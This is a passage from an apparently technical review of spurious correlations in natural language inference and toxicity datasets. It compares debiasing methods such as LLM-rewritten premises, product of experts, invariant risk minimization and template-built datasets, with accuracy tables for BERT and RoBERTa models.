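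Because the neutral pairs are missing, the bigrams also still help predict the label. "Nobody is" used to appear only in contradictions. After the rewriting, half of its pairs are contradictions and half are entailments. Román Jaimes describes a share of 0.5 as chance level, but with three labels the null proportion is 1/3. At a share of 0.5, a bigram needs only about 200 examples to exceed the threshold of z = 4.96. For a bigram that used to appear only in neutral pairs, such as "tall human", half of the pairs are still neutral, although neutral pairs are rare in the set.

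The rewriting could also have introduced a new artifact. If GPT-5 mini's premises differ in style from photo captions, a model can learn that this style rules out "neutral". Premise words are balanced across the labels in SNLI, but they may not be in the rewritten premises. An auditor should therefore rerun the word tests on both the premises and the hypotheses, and train a premise-only model.

### Can a test from the same source show robustness?

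The test pairs contain the ten highest-ranked bigrams, which were also used in training, and the same language models wrote and checked the rewritten premises. The rise from 63.5% to 81.0% across 468 pairs is far too large to be due to chance, so the model handles these bigrams better when GPT-5 mini edits the premise. Part of the gain may come from the model learning what GPT-5 mini's edits look like, including that they never lead to the label "neutral".

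Román Jaimes reports no results on outside tests such as HANS, so the evidence doesn't extend to other artifacts or to other people's sentences. Training on some of the flagged bigrams and testing on others would show whether the model has learned to compare the sentences or only to discount certain phrases. Another useful addition would be premises that people rewrote, such as the 300 by Srikanth and Rudinger, who also kept the hypotheses fixed.

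### Changing words without using the test results

After finding the skewed subjects and verbs in SNLI, Nguyen tried a simpler kind of augmentation. Nguyen used software to change the hypotheses at random while keeping their labels, then added the altered pairs to the original training data. An effective method should lower the accuracy of a hypothesis-only model without reducing that of a model that sees both premise and hypothesis.

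| Change to the hypothesis | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Accuracy with both sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 88.3% |
| Random characters | 69.3% | 88.7% |
| Similar words (word2vec) | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| Synonyms from a paraphrase database | 69.6% | 89.0% |
| Synonyms from WordNet | 69.2% | 88.8% |
| Words drawn by their frequency statistics (tf-idf) | 68.8% | 88.6% |

The largest drop in hypothesis-only accuracy is 1.1 points, and one method raised that accuracy slightly. With about 10,000 test pairs, each score has a standard error of nearly half a point, so most of these differences could be noise.

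The formula for edits explains the weak effect. Because the label never changes, s is 0, and a word that stays in the hypothesis keeps its full association. A word that replaces another gets the same label. If the software changes "sleeping" to "dozing" in a contradiction, the model is trained on one more contradiction that contains a word for sleep. Nguyen acknowledges that the augmentation did not use the statistical test results and suggests targeting the most biased words in future, but that would help only if the new examples also had different labels.

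### Training against the flagged patterns

An auditor can also use the flagged patterns in training without writing new examples. Ravuru and Srivastava compared several ways of doing this with the patterns that UNMASK had found. Besides retraining only the last layer on balanced groups, they tried a product of experts, which works like this:

1. Train a small "bias model" that sees only which flagged patterns are present.
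2. For each training example, multiply the bias model's probability for each label by the main model's, and rescale the results to add up to 1.
3. Adjust the main model to improve these combined predictions.
4. After training, discard the bias model and use the main model alone.

Suppose a hypothesis contains a negation, and the bias model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and each of the other labels 0.1. The main model still gives each label 1/3, so the combined probabilities are also 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the pair is a contradiction, training pushes the main model towards the correct label with a strength of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the pair is an entailment, the strength is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. In ordinary training, it would be 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67 in both cases. The main model therefore learns less from examples that the pattern already explains and more from the exceptions.

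A weighted version also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. The table shows accuracy on HANS for models trained on MultiNLI and accuracy on the worst of 16 groups of comments in CivilComments. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | Worst group, BERT | Worst group, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.4% | 74.5% | 59.0% | 55.7% |
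| Last layer retrained | No gain | No gain | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 78.0% | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Weighted product of experts | 65.0% | 78.6% | 64.7% | 61.8% |

The product of experts helps on both tasks, but on toxicity it helps less than retraining the last layer. Retraining the last layer gives results similar to a published score of 70.1% for BERT with hand-labelled groups.

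The gain on HANS is less impressive than it looks. Half of the pairs in HANS are entailments, so a model that always predicts entailment gets 50%. Ordinary BERT almost always predicted entailment. It got 9.5% right on non-entailed pairs that share the same words, such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". The product of experts raised this to 54.3%, with single runs between 37% and 75%. Its accuracy on the two other kinds of non-entailed pairs was only 15% and 29%.

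Ravuru and Srivastava also repeated their editing check on the retrained models. Removing a flagged pattern changed BERT's predictions 62% less after last-layer retraining and 52% less after product-of-experts training, but only product-of-experts training improved accuracy on HANS. A smaller change in predictions is therefore not enough to show that a model has become more robust, since it would also occur if the model were less confident about everything.

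The choice of test groups matters here, as it did for the rewritten premises. On MultiNLI, they also measured performance on the worst group when examples are divided by label and negation. They treat this result as secondary to the HANS result because negation is one of the patterns they trained against.

Training against flagged patterns can also reduce accuracy when those patterns are legitimate evidence. Ravuru and Srivastava applied eight methods to such patterns, the sentiment words flagged in IMDB. Seven of the methods changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The eighth, which erases the patterns' directions from the model's internal representation, reduced accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%.

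### Identity terms or insults

To test whether UNMASK's search was worthwhile, Ravuru and Srivastava compared its ten patterns, six of which covered identity terms, with the ten insults that have the highest PMI in CivilComments. The figures are BERT's worst-group accuracy, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Source of the patterns | Last layer retrained | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
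| Ten words with the highest PMI | 64.8% (± 6.9) | 69.3% (± 1.1) |
| UNMASK | 71.8% (± 1.9) | 66.0% (± 1.0) |

UNMASK's patterns do better than PMI's under the first method and worse under the second, the product of experts. The seven-point lead under the first method is less certain because the PMI runs varied so much. It is about 1.7 times its standard error, while the smaller gap under the product of experts is about four times its standard error.

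The results for each of the 16 groups help explain the reversal. Under the product of experts, UNMASK's patterns gave higher accuracy than the average of three simpler pattern sets on all eight groups of non-toxic comments, by up to 6.1 points, but lower accuracy on all eight groups of toxic comments, by up to 5.9 points. Average accuracy over the 16 groups was almost the same, at 77.6% for UNMASK and 78.1% for PMI. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that training against identity terms weakened the link between these terms and toxicity, so the model flagged fewer harmless comments about identity groups but missed more abusive ones.

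Worst-group accuracy does not show this trade-off because it measures only the lowest-scoring group. A model that predicts "toxic" less often would produce the same pattern, so the methods should also be compared at several decision thresholds. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on which error does more harm where the classifier is used.

An auditor could first list the words that must not predict the label, then build the groups from that list. The list would include "male" and "female", which UNMASK missed, and leave out the insults, which ought to predict toxicity. None of the alternatives Ravuru and Srivastava tested used such a list.

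### Learning only what holds across environments

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalizes a model for relying on associations whose strength differs between "environments", such as different websites. It requires training data from at least two environments but doesn't require a list of patterns.

Suppose there are two labels, and a token agrees with the label in 70% of the texts in one environment and 90% in the other. Ordinary training combines the two, so a model that sees only this token will learn to give the matching label a probability of 80%, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second. The IRM penalty measures this mismatch by taking the slope of each environment's loss as all the model's scores are scaled up or down slightly, and squaring it. Here the slopes are 0.14 and −0.14, and their squares add up to 0.038. With a penalty weight of 100, using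 the token adds a penalty of 3.8 but lowers the combined loss by only 0.39 compared with guessing, so the model does better by ignoring the token. An equally useful word that agreed with the label 80% of the time in both environments would have no penalty.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested whether the origin of an association affects how well this works. They planted or induced three kinds in texts:

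- **Produced by the label.** The label determines which token appears, much as the assigned label led SNLI's workers to write "nobody".
- **Confounding.** A hidden third factor influences both the feature and the label, as when one forum has more football and more abuse.
- **Selection.** Examples in which the feature and the label agree are more likely to enter the dataset.

They trained a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model, DistilBERT, and reversed the association in the test data. The table shows how many percentage points higher IRM scored on this test than ordinary training did.

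| Origin | Helpfulness of book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced by the label | 55.5 | 38.1 | 58.1 |
| Confounding | 13.7 | 45.5 | 6.9 |
| Selection | 17.7 | 8.0 | 49.2 |

IRM gained in all nine cases but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data where the association still held. Grunenwald and colleagues conclude that the origin matters less than whether the association is stronger in some environments than in others.

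Their evidence is weakest for confounding. They chose the penalty weight by comparing accuracy on reversed test data, which favours IRM. Even so, for confounding, ordinary training beat all four penalty weights in each of the 12 combinations of dataset and label noise. This comparison averaged over several strengths of association, which may be why it disagrees with the main results.

IRM needs different environments, which is a serious obstacle for an audit. "Nobody" is about equally associated with contradiction in any two random halves of SNLI, so IRM would treat the association as reliable. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work by Dranker, He and Belinkov in which IRM helped little when the environments were MultiNLI's genres, but did better when they were built to differ in a known bias. An auditor could build such environments from the flagged words, but would need enough examples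 where a word appears with a different label to vary how often the word and its usual label occur together. If the dataset records who wrote each text, splitting it by annotator might expose personal habits, though not habits that came from shared instructions.

IRM also helped with some less artificial associations. In biographies where gender predicted profession 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, it raised average accuracy on reversed data from 43% to 79%. Another test inserted actors' names into movie reviews, with Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. Misleading names lowered an ordinary model's accuracy by 18.6 points, but lowered an IRM model's accuracy by only 4.9 points when the penalty weight was 100. That IRM model was less accurate overall, at 70.4% compared with 73.9% for the ordinary model. With a penalty weight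 of 10, overall accuracy was 74.5%, but misleading names still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points.

### Testing while building the dataset

Associations are easier to correct before a dataset is finished. In *JAMP*, Sugimoto, Onoe and Yanaka (2023) ran Gardner and colleagues' test while generating a Japanese NLI dataset about time. Software filled templates with verbs, nouns and dates, and a rule determined each label. For example, reaching a goal within six years entails reaching it within seven, but not within five.

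Each template produced the same number of examples for each of its possible labels. When a word was still associated with a label, the researchers changed the vocabulary or the templates. In one original template, two premises entailed that Smith left before Anderson. The researchers added a version with the same premises and the conclusion that Smith left after Anderson, which is a contradiction.

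In Jamp, only one word, the verb form "ita", was above the significance curve, and only slightly. Many words were above it in an earlier English dataset on the same subject. The comparison may not be fair, since Sugimoto and colleagues mention a sample of 100,000 examples without making clear which dataset it came from, and Jamp's published training set has only 9,750.

Jamp passed the word test, but that did not ensure that models trained on it learned the task. After training, a large Japanese RoBERTa model got 97% right on the kinds of time problem it had seen and 44.5% on related new kinds. Its errors were often on new problems that closely resembled a training problem but had a different label. The model had apparently learned which label went with which sentence pattern, and a test on single words can't detect that.

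People who collect sentences from crowd workers have less control than those who write templates, but they can test each batch as it arrives. If "nobody" was as common in SNLI's early pairs as in the whole dataset, it would have appeared about 43 times in the first 10,000, almost always in contradictions, with a z-statistic of about 9. The makers could then have asked for entailed and neutral hypotheses containing the word, with 98% of the data still to collect. To keep workers from forming such habits, Gardner and colleagues suggest showing them images instead of text, or giving them randomly chosen words to include.
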